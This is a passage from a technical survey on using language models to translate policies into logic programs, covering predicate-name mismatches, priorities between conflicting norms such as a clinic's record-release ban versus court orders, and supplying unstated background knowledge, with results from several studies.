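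Renaming would not be enough either, because the missing piece is usually a rule. Suppose the clinic may destroy an old record if it has complied with clause 4, which requires it to warn the patient and to send a copy to any patient who asks for one. A translation of clause 4 contains duties to warn and to send copies, but no atom that means "the clinic has complied with clause 4". Someone has to define it:

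```
may_destroy(P) :- old_record(P), complied(4,P).

complied(4,P)  :- patient(P), not breached(4,P).
breached(4,P)  :- patient(P), not warned(P).
breached(4,P)  :- copy_requested(P), not copy_sent(P).
```

The definition uses `breached` because the second duty is conditional. If Ben never asked for a copy, a clinic that has warned him has complied without sending one. A simpler rule that required both `warned(P)` and `copy_sent(P)` would stop the clinic from destroying his record.

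### Evidence from first-order logic

The best measurements of how much names vary come from translation into first-order logic, a classical logic with "every" and "some" but no default negation. Suo and Emami (2026) had GPT-4.1 and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, translate 150 sentences from FOLIO, a set of reasoning problems with expert-written formulas. When the models chose their own vocabulary, between 71% and 78% of the translations contained names that differed from the expert's. When GPT-4.1 received the expert's list of predicates with each sentence, it used only predicates from that list.

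Names also caused a large share of the mistakes. Of the 29 translations the reviewers finally judged wrong, 14 used different vocabulary from the reference and 15 had errors in logical structure.

Vossel, Mossakowski and Gehrke (2025), in *Advancing Natural Language Formalization to First Order Logic with Fine-tuned LLMs*, separated the two kinds of error more directly. They trained several models on about 36,000 pairs of sentences and formulas and used a theorem prover to test whether each new formula was equivalent to the reference. They then repeated the test after replacing names in the model's formula with similarly spelled names from the reference. The results below are for their best model, Flan-T5-XXL:

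| Information given to the model | Equivalent formulas | After matching similar names |
|---|---|---|
| the sentence only | 38.8% | 54.8% |
| the sentence and the correct names | 70.3% | little change |
| the same, plus names from five other formulas | 69.1% | 69.2% |
| the sentence and names predicted in a separate step | 28.3% | 39.0% |

Matching the predicate names afterwards turned 16% of the formulas from wrong to right, so their logical structure was already correct. Supplying the names beforehand helped about twice as much. A list of names also shows the model how finely to divide the sentence into predicates, and renaming can't correct that division later. For example, if one formula has `ProtectFromRain(x)` and the other has separate predicates for protection and rain, replacing a name won't make them match.

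The separate prediction step made the results worse, as it had for the telecommunications code. In the study by Vossel and colleagues, the second model had trained only on correct lists of names, so it had probably learned to use whatever names it received.

Both studies compare single sentences with a reference, so neither measures how often a model's own rules fail to connect because their predicate names don't match. A model that always wrote `patient_consented` where an expert wrote `consent` would differ from the reference, but its rules would still work together. The results do show how many reasonable names a condition can have. The training and test data of Vossel and colleagues contain almost 63,000 different predicates in about 50,000 formulas.

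### Fixing the vocabulary in advance

The most direct remedy is a schema like the one Nair and colleagues use for case facts, extended to every predicate the rules may use. It lists the number and meaning of each predicate's arguments. *PolicyKG* (2026) describes a system that translates institutional policies into SHACL, a language for checking whether the data in a knowledge graph follow rules. With a simple prompt, the language model generated property names that were not in the institution's data, so the checks applied to nothing. The names also changed whenever the model translated the same policy again. The system therefore ties its vocabulary to the institution's existing list of concepts.

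For the clinic, an entry might be `consent(P)`, with the explanation "patient P has agreed to the release of P's own record". The explanation matters as much as the name, because a model that sees only `consent` may also use it for consent to surgery. Human coders also benefit from a common list. Those who encoded the Australian Copyright Act agreed on far more rules after they had settled on common terms.

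A schema works best for facts that the clinic already records. Intermediate predicates are harder to list in advance because they depend on how the translator organizes the rules. GPT-4o kept changing the names of these predicates when it wrote rules for the European Arrest Warrant. A fixed list can also lack a concept that the policy needs. A model that cannot add names then has to omit the condition or use the nearest available name, so it should have a way to report that a concept is missing.

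For a long policy, the full list of predicate names may be too much for one prompt. Horner and colleagues suggest retrieving only the names relevant to the current snippet, but they did not test this. An experiment by Vossel and colleagues is encouraging, since adding names from five other formulas lowered the model's performance by only about one percentage point. But their list always included every correct name, and the irrelevant ones came from randomly chosen sentences. In a policy, the other names come from neighbouring clauses and may differ from the correct one by a single word. Retrieval can also miss the correct name. For example, a search based on shared words would not connect "authorises disclosure" in clause 30 with "consents to release" in clause 1.

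### Finding conditions that nothing can supply

A script can find many unmatched predicate names without analyzing their meaning. Every condition in a program needs a source, either a rule that concludes it or a fact that a case may contain. The script can list the conditions that have neither, as well as the conclusions that no other rule uses and that are not among the program's intended outputs.

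The solver clingo already does part of this. When it finds a condition that no rule or fact could produce, it prints the message "atom does not occur in any rule head" and continues. The message is easy to ignore because it also appears when a case has no facts of some kind. For example, if no patient in the file has a suspended court order, clingo reports `suspended` too. The line `#defined suspended/1.` declares that this predicate may be empty. If the translator adds such a line for every fact in the schema, any remaining message indicates a real gap.

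In the program for clauses 1 and 7, this check would report `consent` unless the schema lists it as a fact. In that case, only the list of unused conclusions would show that no rule uses `patient_consented`. For the telecommunications code, the check would find `clause8.2.1.c.complied` immediately. To find `ab(prohibition,X)`, it would have to compare the first argument as well as the predicate, because other rules use `ab` correctly.

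Some mismatches appear on neither list. Suppose a model wrote the schema together with the rules, and half of the policy uses `consent` while the other half uses `patient_consented`. If the schema contains both, every condition has a possible source. Ann's consent then counts in both halves only if the model that reads her file fills in both atoms.

### Merging names afterwards

Fixing a program that already has too many names requires deciding which ones mean the same thing. Horner and colleagues propose a step between choosing the atoms and writing the rules, in which software groups similar atoms and a language model decides whether to merge each group. They did not test this either, but systems that compare formulas have to solve the same problem. Suo and Emami match names by similarity of meaning, using a language model's numerical representation of each word, and fall back on spelling.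 Their method matched 59–65% of the differing names. When important names remain unmatched, it marks the score as unreliable instead of treating the translation as wrong.

Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, are more cautious. Their system for checking first-order translations matches two predicates only if they have the same number of arguments and differ just in spelling or grammatical form, such as "saw" and "see". Each predicate can have only one match. Because the system never merges synonyms, it would treat `consent` and `agreement` as different predicates, but its strict rules would also avoid most false matches.

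Spelling alone is a poor guide to whether two predicate names mean the same thing. Changing `consent` into the 17-character name `patient_consented` takes ten single-character edits, while changing `consent_to_release` into the 20-character name `consent_to_treatment` takes only seven. A program that merged names by spelling would merge the second pair before the first.

Merging the second pair would be a serious mistake. The clinic needs consent to treatment before an operation and consent to release before it hands over a record. If both become `consent(P)`, agreeing to an operation lifts the ban on releasing the record:

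| Ann has agreed to | Correct program | Release consent has two unmatched names | Both kinds of consent merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| release | no ban | ban | no ban |
| treatment only | ban | ban | no ban |
| neither | ban | ban | ban |

Almost every hospital patient has agreed to treatment, so the merged program would release nearly all the records. The program with unmatched names withholds Ann's record even though she agreed to its release. She will probably complain, and the clinic can then correct the program and send the record, but it cannot take back a record it has already released.

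Missing a merge is not always safer than making a wrong one. If two rules use different names for a court order, the program can lose the clinic's duty to obey it. But a missed merge usually leaves an unmatched name that a script can find. A wrong merge removes that evidence, because every condition then has a source and every conclusion has a use. Nobody can tell from the program that the policy distinguished two kinds of consent.

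A model could easily make a mistake when merging the names for the 15-day limit. `cannotResolveIn15Days` and `resolvable15Days` are similar in topic and spelling but have opposite meanings. Merging them without negating one would make a rule for complaints that the supplier cannot resolve in time apply to those that it can. `resolvedBy15Days` differs from both if it means that the supplier has already resolved the complaint.

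A language model may judge such cases better if it sees the rules as well as the names. In *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) used models to name predicates that a rule-learning program had left with placeholders such as `inv`. If `inv(A,B)` holds whenever A is the mother or the father of B, a suitable name is `parent`. The researchers report promising results on hand-written rules, though their task did not include deciding which predicates to merge. They also warn that the same prompt can produce different answers in different runs. It would therefore be safer to have the model propose each name once and use an ordinary script to insert it everywhere, which also prevents the model from changing the rules while renaming predicates.

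A translator can also link two names without deleting either:

```
consent(P) :- patient_consented(P).
-resolvable15Days(X) :- cannotResolveIn15Days(X).
```

The first rule repairs the program for clauses 1 and 7, and the second links two names with opposite meanings. If a link turns out to be wrong, deleting one line undoes it. A link can also run in one direction only. With `consent(P) :- written_consent(P).`, written consent counts wherever the policy requires any consent, but spoken consent does not satisfy a clause that requires writing. Strong negation needs a link of its own. If another rule derives `-patient_consented(ann)` from a signed refusal, the program still cannot derive `-consent(ann)` until someone adds `-consent(P) :- -patient_consented(P).`

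## Conflicting norms and their order of priority

Once a program uses one name for each act, conflicts between its norms become visible. If a court orders the release of Ann's record, the clinic's ban and its duty to obey the court both apply to the same act. A translator has to work out which norms can conflict, which one prevails, and on what grounds.

The text sometimes settles the order of priority, so the translator only has to transcribe it, but often someone has to make a legal or moral decision that the text leaves open. Either way, the result can be the same line of code, such as `r3 > r1`, so a reader of the finished program cannot tell whether a priority came from the text or was invented.

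### Grounds for preferring one norm

The clearest ground for ranking one norm above another is an explicit phrase. A clause that begins "notwithstanding clause 1" prevails over clause 1, and one that begins "subject to clause 7" gives way to clause 7.

Without such a phrase, a translator has to rely on general principles. *Plausible Reasoning and First-Order Plausible Logic* (2026) lists four common ones: prefer the more specific rule, the more authoritative rule (national law over state law, for example), the more recent rule, or the more reliable rule. At the clinic, the rule about court orders takes priority under the specificity principle because it covers only some patients, while the ban covers all of them. But the principles can conflict. If a newer law banned the release of medical records and did not mention courts, the ban would take priority under recency, but the rule about court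 orders would still take priority under specificity.

Conflicts can be hard to find. The ban and the court order concern the same act, so a script could detect the clash. But suppose the clinic must deliver Ann's original X-rays to the court on Monday and must also have them ready for her operation that morning. These duties concern different acts and conflict only because the X-rays cannot be in two places at once. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, make the search for incompatible acts a separate step in their method for encoding norms, and they note that whether acts are incompatible has to be determined from context. For instance, someone can usually watch a film while browsing the internet, but perhaps not on an old smartphone.

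*From Statute to Control Flow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes NormBench, a collection of 2,290 legal and corporate provisions in Chinese and English. Its annotators could rank two overlapping exceptions only if the provision contained an explicit cue, and they had to record the words that justified the ranking. If the text did not settle the order, they marked the passage "Ambiguous". Even with these rules, legally trained annotators working independently on the complex passages agreed exactly on which exception limits which rule only 65.9% of the time. After they discussed their differences, agreement rose to 86.8%.

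### The court order in three encodings

Consent and suspended orders aside, a translator can give the court order priority over the ban in three ways. The first is to state the superiority pair `r3 > r1`, as in the clinic's DDL theory, where r1 is the ban and r3 is the duty to obey the court.

The second is an ASP program in which the weaker rule has an extra condition with default negation:

```
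forbidden(X)  :- patient(X), not obligatory(X).
obligatory(X) :- patient(X), court_order(X).
```

The third uses weak constraints, written `:~`, which an answer set may violate at a penalty. In the notation of the solver DLV, the brackets after a weak constraint contain its weight and level. The solver selects the answer sets with the lowest total weight of violated constraints at the highest level, and uses lower levels only to break ties.

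```
release(X)  :- patient(X), not withhold(X).
withhold(X) :- patient(X), not release(X).

:~ patient(X), release(X).      [1:1]
:~ court_order(X), withhold(X). [1:2]
```

The first two lines are the careless drafter's rules from earlier, which let the clinic either release or withhold a record. That freedom is useful here because the weak constraints rank the two options. If a court has ordered the release of Ann's record, releasing it incurs a penalty of 1 at level 1 and withholding it incurs a penalty of 1 at level 2, which takes priority, so the best answer set releases it. Without a court order, withholding incurs no penalty, so the best answer set withholds the record.

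With the priority in place, all three encodings require the clinic to obey the court. They differ when nobody has ranked the two norms:

| Encoding without a ranking | Result when a court orders release |
|---|---|
| No superiority pair | DDL proves neither the ban nor the duty |
| No `not` condition in either ASP rule | One answer set contains both the ban and the duty |
| A `not` condition in both ASP rules | Two answer sets, one with the ban and one with the duty |
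| Weak constraints with the same level and weight | Two equally good answer sets, one that releases the record and one that withholds it |

An answer set with both the ban and the duty is the easiest outcome to catch, because one extra rule, `conflict(X) :- forbidden(X), obligatory(X).`, reports every such case. The tie between weak constraints is easier to miss. By default, clingo stops once it has found one best answer set, so the clinic could get a definite instruction that depends on the solver's search and not on the policy.

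A reversed priority causes no error message in any of the encodings. If the translator writes `r1 > r3`, swaps the two levels, or puts `not forbidden(X)` in the rule for court orders instead of putting `not obligatory(X)` in the ban, the program still runs, but the ban overrides every court order that conflicts with it.

Weak constraints also differ from DDL in how they treat the losing norm. In DDL, the ban no longer holds once the court order defeats it. With weak constraints, releasing the record still adds a penalty of 1, as if the clinic had breached its duty of confidentiality for a good reason. This describes a lawful release oddly, though it may suit a moral conflict in which someone has to break a promise.

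The choice between levels and weights matters when several minor norms conflict with a major one. Suppose a court issues a single order for the records of four patients, and the clinic must comply fully or not at all. If the order is on a higher level, no number of confidential records can outweigh it. If all the norms are on one level, with a weight of 3 for the order and 1 for each record, releasing the records carries a penalty of 4 and refusing carries a penalty of 3, so refusing is the preferred outcome. Hatschka and colleagues recommend levels when one duty simply outranks another, and weights when several lesser duties together may equal or outweigh it.

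### Moral dilemmas with penalty levels

Hatschka and colleagues wrote their encodings by hand to test ASP on standard puzzles about obligation. In one of these, Plato's dilemma, a mother has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but her child urgently needs to go to hospital. She can't do both, and most people would agree that the child comes first. Standard deontic logic cannot express this ranking, and it makes everything obligatory when two obligations contradict each other.

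All their encodings share a common core. For each act, the core lets the solver guess whether the act is obligatory, whether it is forbidden and whether the agent does it. It excludes any answer set in which an act is both obligatory and forbidden, or obligatory but not done. It also charges 1 at level 1 for each obligation or prohibition, so that the solver does not add any without a reason. The dilemma itself then needs three lines, shown here with simpler names:

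```
:~ emergency, -obligatory(help). [1:3]
:~ -obligatory(meet).            [1:2]
:- do(meet), do(help).
```

The first two lines charge for failing to recognize a duty, and the third rules out doing both acts. The possible outcomes in an emergency cost the following:

| Recognized duty | Level 3 | Level 2 | Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help the child | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Meet the friend | 1 | 0 | 1 |
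| Neither | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Helping the child is the better option at level 3, so the lower levels don't affect the result. The solver only does the arithmetic. The researchers made the moral judgment when they chose the numbers 3 and 2 to get the answer they already wanted.

For larger sets of norms, they describe a procedure that turns pairwise rankings into levels. Duties that outrank no other duty go on level 2. Once these are removed, the duties that now outrank nothing go on level 3, and so on. This can create rankings that nobody chose. Suppose the clinic has a third norm, that no record may leave the building during an audit, and nobody has decided whether it gives way to a court order. The ban on release and the audit rule outrank nothing, so both go on level 2. The court order outranks the ban, so it goes on level 3, which also places it above the audit rule. If a court orders the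 release of a record during an audit, the program releases it.

Hatschka and colleagues acknowledge that their approach makes all obligations comparable, and that some systems of norms may need solutions that are not comparable. A superiority relation avoids this problem because it ranks only the pairs it lists, and it does not have to be transitive. In the clinic's full theory, a suspension defeats a court order and a court order defeats the ban, but the theory does not need to rank the suspension above the ban, since both count against release.

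The researchers also compared their method with an existing DDL system in versions of Pac-Man with added norms. In one version, the player must not eat ghosts. Over 1,000 games, the player supervised by the ASP program ate an average of 0.013 blue and 0.018 orange ghosts per game, compared with 0.023 and 0.020 under DDL. The ASP version was also faster, averaging 6.7 seconds instead of 10.1. Weak constraints can therefore work well when people set the levels. However, even simple norms needed many of them, because the program had to cover each position in which a move could lead to eating a ghost.

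### Stated priorities in models' translations

Language models can usually transcribe a priority that the text states outright, as in Ishay and Lee's problems with stated preferences. Laws tend to express priority less directly, through clauses that limit one another, and NormBench tests this case.

For each provision, a model must produce a tree of rules and exceptions, with every part linked to the exact words that support it. An exception appears twice in the tree, as a condition of its own branch and as an exclusion in the branch of the general rule. The exclusion has the same role as the `not` condition in the clinic's ban. Chen and colleagues scored how well the models found the relevant words and how well they attached the parts to one another. Both scores are F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives the share of exceptions found in passages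 that contain them:

| Model | Finding the words | Attaching the parts | Exceptions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.45 | 0.25 | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 64% |

The models were much better at finding the words of an exception than at identifying the rule it limits, and they had even more trouble with exceptions to exceptions. GPT-5.2 scored 0.22 for attachment in passages without exceptions, 0.18 with one layer of exceptions, and 0.07 with two or more. The clinic's suspended court order has two layers, because the suspension limits the court order, which limits the ban.

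This scoring is strict, since it counts a part as wrong if it is linked to slightly different words. A more lenient comparison of whole trees gave the three models about 0.6, and Chen and colleagues conclude that people could repair many of the trees. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. In another test, Claude Opus 4.5 was given the same provisions in Chinese and in their official English translations, and it produced trees with different structures in more than 60% of cases. This result is harder to explain by strict scoring. A law has the same priorities in both languages, so at least one tree in each of those pairs must have been wrong or have reflected a choice that the text left open.

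Horner and colleagues left out the superiority relation because their clauses seldom needed it, and they suggest adding it later with better prompts or a separate stage. As a result, the solved example about confidential complaints in their prompt does not rank the duty of confidentiality against the duty to disclose information to the ombudsman. If the ombudsman asks for the information, DDL therefore proves neither duty. A model that followed the example closely would write both sides of a conflict and leave it unresolved.

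### Explicit overrides in LOGicalThought

Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LOGicalThought*, did ask language models to write priorities. Their target is ErgoAI, a logic programming system in which rules can have labels and one label can override another. In ErgoAI's notation, where a question mark introduces a variable and `\neg` is strong negation, the clinic's conflict might look like this:

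```
@{ban}    \neg may_release(?X) :- patient(?X).
@{court}  may_release(?X) :- court_order(?X).
\overrides(court, ban).
```

According to *Multi-paradigm Logic Programming in the ErgoAI System* (2026), ErgoAI adds an argumentation theory to the program to specify what happens when one rule overrides another or when two conclusions conflict. In one example, a person would believe that a virus has both high and low potency if the program ignored the rule priorities, but with the override, the person believes only that it has high potency.

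In LOGicalThought, a language model first selects the relevant guidelines and lists the relations between them, including which clause overrides which. It then turns this list into an ErgoAI program. The system discards any lines that do not compile and runs the rest. Finally, a language model decides whether a given statement follows from the guidelines, contradicts them or does neither, using the program, its results and the list of relations as evidence.

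Nananukul and colleagues tested the system on four datasets. They had GPT-4o rewrite statements to test negation, implication or defeasible reasoning. The defeasible statements have the form "rule unless exception", and the right answer depends on whether the guidelines and the case make the exception true, make it false or leave it unmentioned.

| Dataset | Subject | Statements | Defeasible |
|---|---|---|---|
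| ContractNLI | Contracts | 1,000 | 314 |
| SARA | US tax law | 261 | 89 |
| BioMedNLI | Clinical trials | 200 | 49 |
| Dungeons & Dragons | Rules of a role-playing game | 149 | 49 |

The baselines were a prompt without the guidelines, a prompt with them, a prompt with solved examples, and step-by-step reasoning over several prompts. LOGicalThought beat the best baseline by 4.41 percentage points, averaged over six models and all types of statement. Small models gained the most. On the tax statements, Mistral 7B improved from 65.1% with its best baseline to 72.4% with LOGicalThought, while o3-mini fell from 72.4% to 69.7%.

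The improvement was smaller on defeasible statements than on the others. The largest gain over the strongest baseline was 5.5 points, compared with 10.2 for negation and 13.2 for implication. On the contracts, which supply more than 60% of the defeasible statements, accuracy fell by 0.8 points. These results are also indirect evidence about priorities, because a model can judge one "unless" correctly without ranking two rules in the guidelines, and the researchers did not count how many overrides were correct.

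One of their sample programs leaves out a ban from the game's rulebook, which says that a creature can't willingly end its move in a space occupied by another creature. The program was meant to test the statement that a character called Nyssa may end her move in an ally's space unless her speed is 0. It contains a rule that lets any creature with a speed above 0 do this, so the model appears to have turned the statement it was supposed to test into a rule. The program also has no override, but adding one would not help without the ban, because there would be no conflict to resolve.

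### Priority expressed in ordinary words

A lawyer who has to check a list of overrides must first learn the notation. Koumi and Kakas (2026), in *LLM-COGNICA*, avoid this by translating policies into a restricted form of English, which software then converts into arguments of different strengths. The form of a sentence determines its strength. A rule with "ALWAYS" is stronger than a plain rule, which is stronger than a rule with "MAYBE", and a condition introduced by "ONLY IF" is stronger than one introduced by "IF". The clinic's policy might become:

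```
IF the record belongs to a patient THEN withhold it.
IF a court has ordered release THEN ALWAYS release it.
```

To test the translation, Koumi and Kakas had several language models write 550 policies, most of them two or three sentences long. o3-mini translated each one, and a manual review found that 203 translations (37%) needed correction. The model was fairly reliable with exceptions but often missed the strength of a rule. It produced translations that needed correction for 91% of the policies that combined plain rules with "ALWAYS" rules. According to Koumi and Kakas, the model failed to recognize a rule's strength when it had to be inferred from several sentences because no single word marked it. An automatic measure of similarity between the original and the translation did not help find the errors, because 35–40% of the translations needed correction whether their similarity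 was high or low.

This is the most direct evidence that models handle priority less well than exceptions, though it covers one small model and policies written by other models. Policies written by people could be harder, since drafters often rely on readers to know which rule takes priority.

### Priorities the text leaves open

If a text does not state which of its conflicting norms takes priority, measures of translation accuracy do not apply to that priority, because the text contains no answer to compare with. It is more useful to test whether a model flags the missing order or adds one.

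Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, give an example in which the language model supplies an order of priority. They had GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model translate explanations into four logics, none of which was ASP or defeasible logic. A theorem prover then checked whether the conclusion followed. If it did not, the model could revise the explanation up to three times. Of their 103 cases, 47 have patterns typical of bioethics, such as conflicts between moral reasons. GPT-4o with KD, the standard logic of obligation, had the highest success rate, 77.67%. First-order logic did worst overall but best on commonsense reasoning.

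In one case, a patient confused by a high fever refuses a simple treatment that would save their life. Respect for autonomy counts against treatment, while concern for the patient's wellbeing counts in favour. The task is to prove that one ought to treat. After the first attempt failed in every logic, GPT-4o revised the first-order version by adding an exception for refusals made without mental competence. With a logic of conditional obligation, it instead added a rule that the duty to promote wellbeing "takes precedence" when a refusal is not autonomous.

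Many doctors would accept that rule, but it was not in the premises. The model added it to complete a proof of a conclusion it had been given. The prover could confirm that the conclusion follows from the rule, but not that the rule is right. If the task had been to prove that one must respect the refusal, a model might have added the opposite priority, and the proof would have been equally valid. Farjami and colleagues measure how well a logic helps a model complete an argument, so their success rates are not evidence that models rank moral reasons correctly.

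Koumi and Kakas designed their system to answer "Maybe" and explain the dilemma when two equally strong arguments support different decisions. They compared it with o3-mini's reasoning on 80 scenarios in which the policy did not settle the answer. In a third of them, two equally strong rules conflicted, and in the others the case left out a necessary condition or an exception. The model received the policies in their translated form, so its errors did not come from misreading the original text. It answered "Maybe" only 40% of the time, and 41% with more reasoning effort. In the remaining scenarios it gave a definite yes or no that the policy did not support.

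A report of a dilemma is useful only if someone with the authority to resolve the dilemma reads it. In one sample policy, a company always accepts requests from department managers and always returns requests that lack the necessary approvals. The system reports a conflict when a manager submits a request without approvals. The policy's owner can resolve it by exempting managers from the approvals or by requiring approvals from managers too. Either solution requires a small change to one sentence, and the original policy gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

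## Supplying the knowledge that rules leave unsaid

A policy can also have gaps that its owner never noticed, because human readers fill them without thinking. The clinic's consent rule doesn't mention children, and people know without a rule that emailing a record releases it. A solver has only the program and the facts of the case, so someone has to write this background knowledge as rules.

### How a missing background rule changes the answer

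Mia is a six-year-old patient, and her father Tom has signed a form agreeing to the release of her record. In a second case, the clinic has emailed Ann's record to a newspaper, although Ann never consented and no court was involved. The facts might be

```
patient(mia).  child(mia).  guardian(tom,mia).  agreed(tom,mia).
patient(ann).  emailed(ann,newspaper).
```

The program cannot derive `consent(mia)`, so it derives `forbidden(mia)`, and the clinic withholds a record that it may release. For Ann, it correctly derives `forbidden(ann)`. But the rule that records breaches, `breach(X) :- released(X), forbidden(X).`, never applies, because nothing derives `released(ann)`. Two more rules correct both results:

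```
consent(X)  :- child(X), guardian(G,X), agreed(G,X).
released(X) :- emailed(X,R).
```

Matching the names would not have closed the first gap, because Tom's agreement and Mia's consent are different things that only the law of guardianship connects. Default negation also hides the gap. In ASP, `not permitted(mia)` holds when the missing knowledge prevents the program from deriving a permission, so the program derives a ban. A classical encoding would derive neither a ban nor a permission for Mia, which might prompt someone to ask why.

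### Modules written by hand

In 2023, systems that joined language models to ASP left this work to people. Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023), in *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning*, used GPT-3 only to turn sentences into atoms. They wrote the background knowledge themselves, as ASP modules that several tasks could share. One module places objects on a grid, and another describes how actions change the world over time. The second contains the law of inertia, shown here in simplified form:

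```
holds(F,T+1) :- holds(F,T), time(T), not terminated(F,T).
```

The clinic also needs the rule that whatever is true at one moment stays true at the next unless something ends it. If Ann signs a consent form on Monday and her insurer asks for the record on Thursday, no clause of the policy establishes that her consent still stands. Because this persistence rule is a default, encoding a clause that ends consent after 90 days takes only a new rule for `terminated`.

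The modules worked well on short stories. On bAbI, a collection of 20 kinds of question about people who move around and carry things, the system answered 99.99% correctly. GPT-3 alone reached 80.3% with solved examples and 86.2% with step-by-step reasoning. On 400 stories about family relations, the system gave 37 wrong answers. Yang and colleagues traced 16 of these to mistakes in the dataset, 21 to GPT-3's reading of the sentences, and none to the hand-written rules.

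*Reliable Natural Language Understanding with Large Language Models and Answer Set Programming* (Rajasekharan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) took the same approach with a system called STAR. STAR runs on s(CASP), an ASP system that works backwards from a question and can print a proof of its answer. One test used QuaRel, a set of 2,771 questions about 19 properties such as friction, heat and speed. A typical question describes a toy car that rolls further on a wood floor than on a carpet, and asks which surface has more resistance. The researchers listed which properties rise together and which move in opposite directions, and added rules for applying the list.

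Adding the hand-written knowledge raised accuracy on the test questions from 63.5% to 85.2% with Curie, a small version of GPT-3. With the much larger Davinci, accuracy was 90.5% with or without it, probably because Davinci had already learned how friction and speed are related. Some of the remaining errors involved properties missing from the hand-written list. For example, when a question mentioned smoke, the model sometimes produced a property called "smoke", but the list covered only heat.

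STAR also powered a restaurant adviser that asks the user for missing details, such as the price range. A clinic's system could likewise ask a clerk whether Tom is Mia's guardian. But someone would first have to write a rule that makes guardianship relevant, because the clerk's answers can supply only facts. Rajasekharan and colleagues similarly wrote a rule for the restaurant adviser that a customer who wants curry will accept Indian or Thai food.

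All these modules cover narrow domains, whereas a medical records policy touches on guardianship, death, email, insurance and much else. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that most commonsense knowledge is hard to obtain in this form. They suggest that language models could supply it, but they did not try this.

### Background knowledge written by the model

Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, had GPT-4.1 fill in the background while translating traffic rules into Prolog. A single prompt takes the model through four stages:

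1. **Semantic roles.** The model identifies who does what, under which conditions and exceptions, and whether the rule obliges, forbids or permits it. It also lists implicit facts that a reader would need.
2. **Scene completion.** The model describes the traffic situation in ordinary language, including whatever the rule takes for granted.
3. **Logical mapping.** The model turns the rule and the scene into Prolog, reusing names from a list of 60 predicates where it can.
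4. **Output.** The model presents the roles, scene, code and a short explanation in a fixed format, which a person can check.

One rule forbids a driver on a road with a solid white line to use the oncoming lane when overtaking. It doesn't mention that such a road has at least two lanes or that the line separates opposing traffic. The model listed both as implicit facts, described a driver stuck behind a slower vehicle, and wrote this rule, shown here with shorter variable names:

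```
prohibited(overtake(D,V)) :-
    driving_on(D,L1), driving_on(V,L1),
    adjacent(L1,L2), oncoming_lane(L2,L1),
    separated_by_line(L1,S,L2), solid_white(S),
    do_by(overtake(D,V), use_lane(D,L2)).
```

Here the background knowledge appears as extra conditions in the prohibition instead of as extra rules. The prohibition is more precise, but each case description must include more facts. If a case description mentions the line between the lanes but not that the lanes are adjacent, the prohibition doesn't apply. A separate rule could derive the missing fact, since lanes with only a line between them are adjacent.

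The test set was 20 rules that German courts had developed about solid white lines. The researchers judged 15 of the four-stage translations correct. When they instead gave 19 solved examples and the original rule to GPT-4.1, 12 translations were correct. With the rule rewritten in a more regular form of English, 11 were correct.

This is weak evidence for scene completion. The four-stage prompt and the direct translation from ordinary English had different outcomes on only five rules. The four-stage prompt got four of these right, and the direct translation got the other one right. In one of the four, the direct translation wrote "and" instead of "or", a mistake that has little to do with background knowledge. The study also did not test the four-stage prompt without its second stage. All three methods failed on a rule that forbids drivers to start overtaking where the lane is too narrow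 to overtake without crossing the line. Zin and colleagues attribute this failure to missing world knowledge, which scene completion was supposed to provide.

### Rules learned from answered examples

If the clinic has already decided many cases, a program can search for background rules that explain the decisions. Borroto, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets*, built such a system for the bAbI stories. The language model Llama 3.3 70B turns each story and question into atoms and specifies which predicates the new rules may use. The solver clingo then tries to answer the question. If the answer is wrong, the learning program ILASP searches for the shortest set of rules under which the right answer holds and the wrong one doesn't.

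Suppose Daniel went to the kitchen and then to the bedroom, and the question is where he is now. The system starts with the law of inertia but doesn't know that going somewhere puts a person there, or that it ends their stay in the previous place. These two rules would supply that knowledge:

```
initiatedAt(be(P,L),T)  :- happensAt(go_to(P,L),T).
terminatedAt(be(P,L),T) :- holdsAt(be(P,L),T), happensAt(go_to(P,M),T).
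```

A single example is not enough to find these rules, because a wrong rule can also fit it. For instance, a rule that ended every stay after one step would still put Daniel in the bedroom. It would fail only in a story where something else happens after he arrives. The researchers used 1,000 training examples for each of the 20 tasks. The system learned a perfect program for 15 tasks without help. It solved two more, one with 97.8% accuracy, after the researchers simplified the search or added a rule for counting. On those 17 tasks, the learned rules did almost as well as the modules that Yang and colleagues wrote by hand.

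The other three tasks were too hard for the learning program, mainly because it had too many possible rules to search. Borroto and colleagues also found that the system struggles with concepts that a story never mentions, such as the idea that someone who receives a gift owns it. This limits its use for filling gaps in a policy, because often no document mentions the missing concept.

The preference for short rules carries a further risk. If only guardians have ever signed for children in the clinic's past cases, the shortest explanation is

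```
consent(X) :- agreed(G,X).
```

This rule fits every past decision, but it would let a neighbour consent to the release of Mia's record. The learner can exclude it only if the examples include a case in which someone without authority signed and the clinic refused. The learner would also reproduce any mistakes in past decisions.

### Connecting actions to moral principles

Ethical rules leave an especially wide gap, because a principle such as "do not harm animals" doesn't list the acts that harm them. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement*, supplied the principles beforehand and had GPT-3.5 write the facts that connect them to a case. One principle is that physical harm to an animal violates the norm of care. For the statement "I crushed the frog", the rules include

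```
violate_care_physical(X,Y) :- physical_harm(X), animal(Y).
animal(X)        :- frog(X).
compression(X)   :- crush(X).
pushing_force(X) :- compression(X).
```

The first rule is a supplied principle, and the others come from the model's facts. No rule connects a pushing force to physical harm, so the solver compares the meanings of the two names numerically and accepts the match because their similarity score, 0.823, is above a threshold of 0.5.

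If the solver cannot prove the violation that the model has proposed, it keeps only the facts that contributed to a proof. The model then writes the missing premises and reconsiders which norm the act violates. An explanation is valid if the solver's proof ends in the violation that the model named. The researchers tested the method on 166 easy and 145 hard statements about wrong acts. The scores for naming the right violation are F1 scores:

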